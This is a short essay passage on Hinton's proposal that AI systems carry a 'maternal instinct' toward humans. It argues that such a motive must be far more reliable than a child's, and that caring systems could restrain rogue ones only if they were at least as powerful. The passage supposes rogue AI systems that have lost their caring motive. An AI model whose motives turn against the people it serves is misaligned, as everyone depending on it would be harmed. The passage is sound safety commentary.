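An AI's motive might also have to be more reliable than a child's. If one daughter in twenty neglects her mother, the other nineteen mothers still receive care, but if everyone depended on one AI system whose motive had a one-in-twenty chance of failing, a failure would affect them all. Hinton expects most caring AI systems to keep their maternal instinct, and he relies on them to protect people from rogue ones. That would work only if the caring systems were at least as powerful as the rogue ones.
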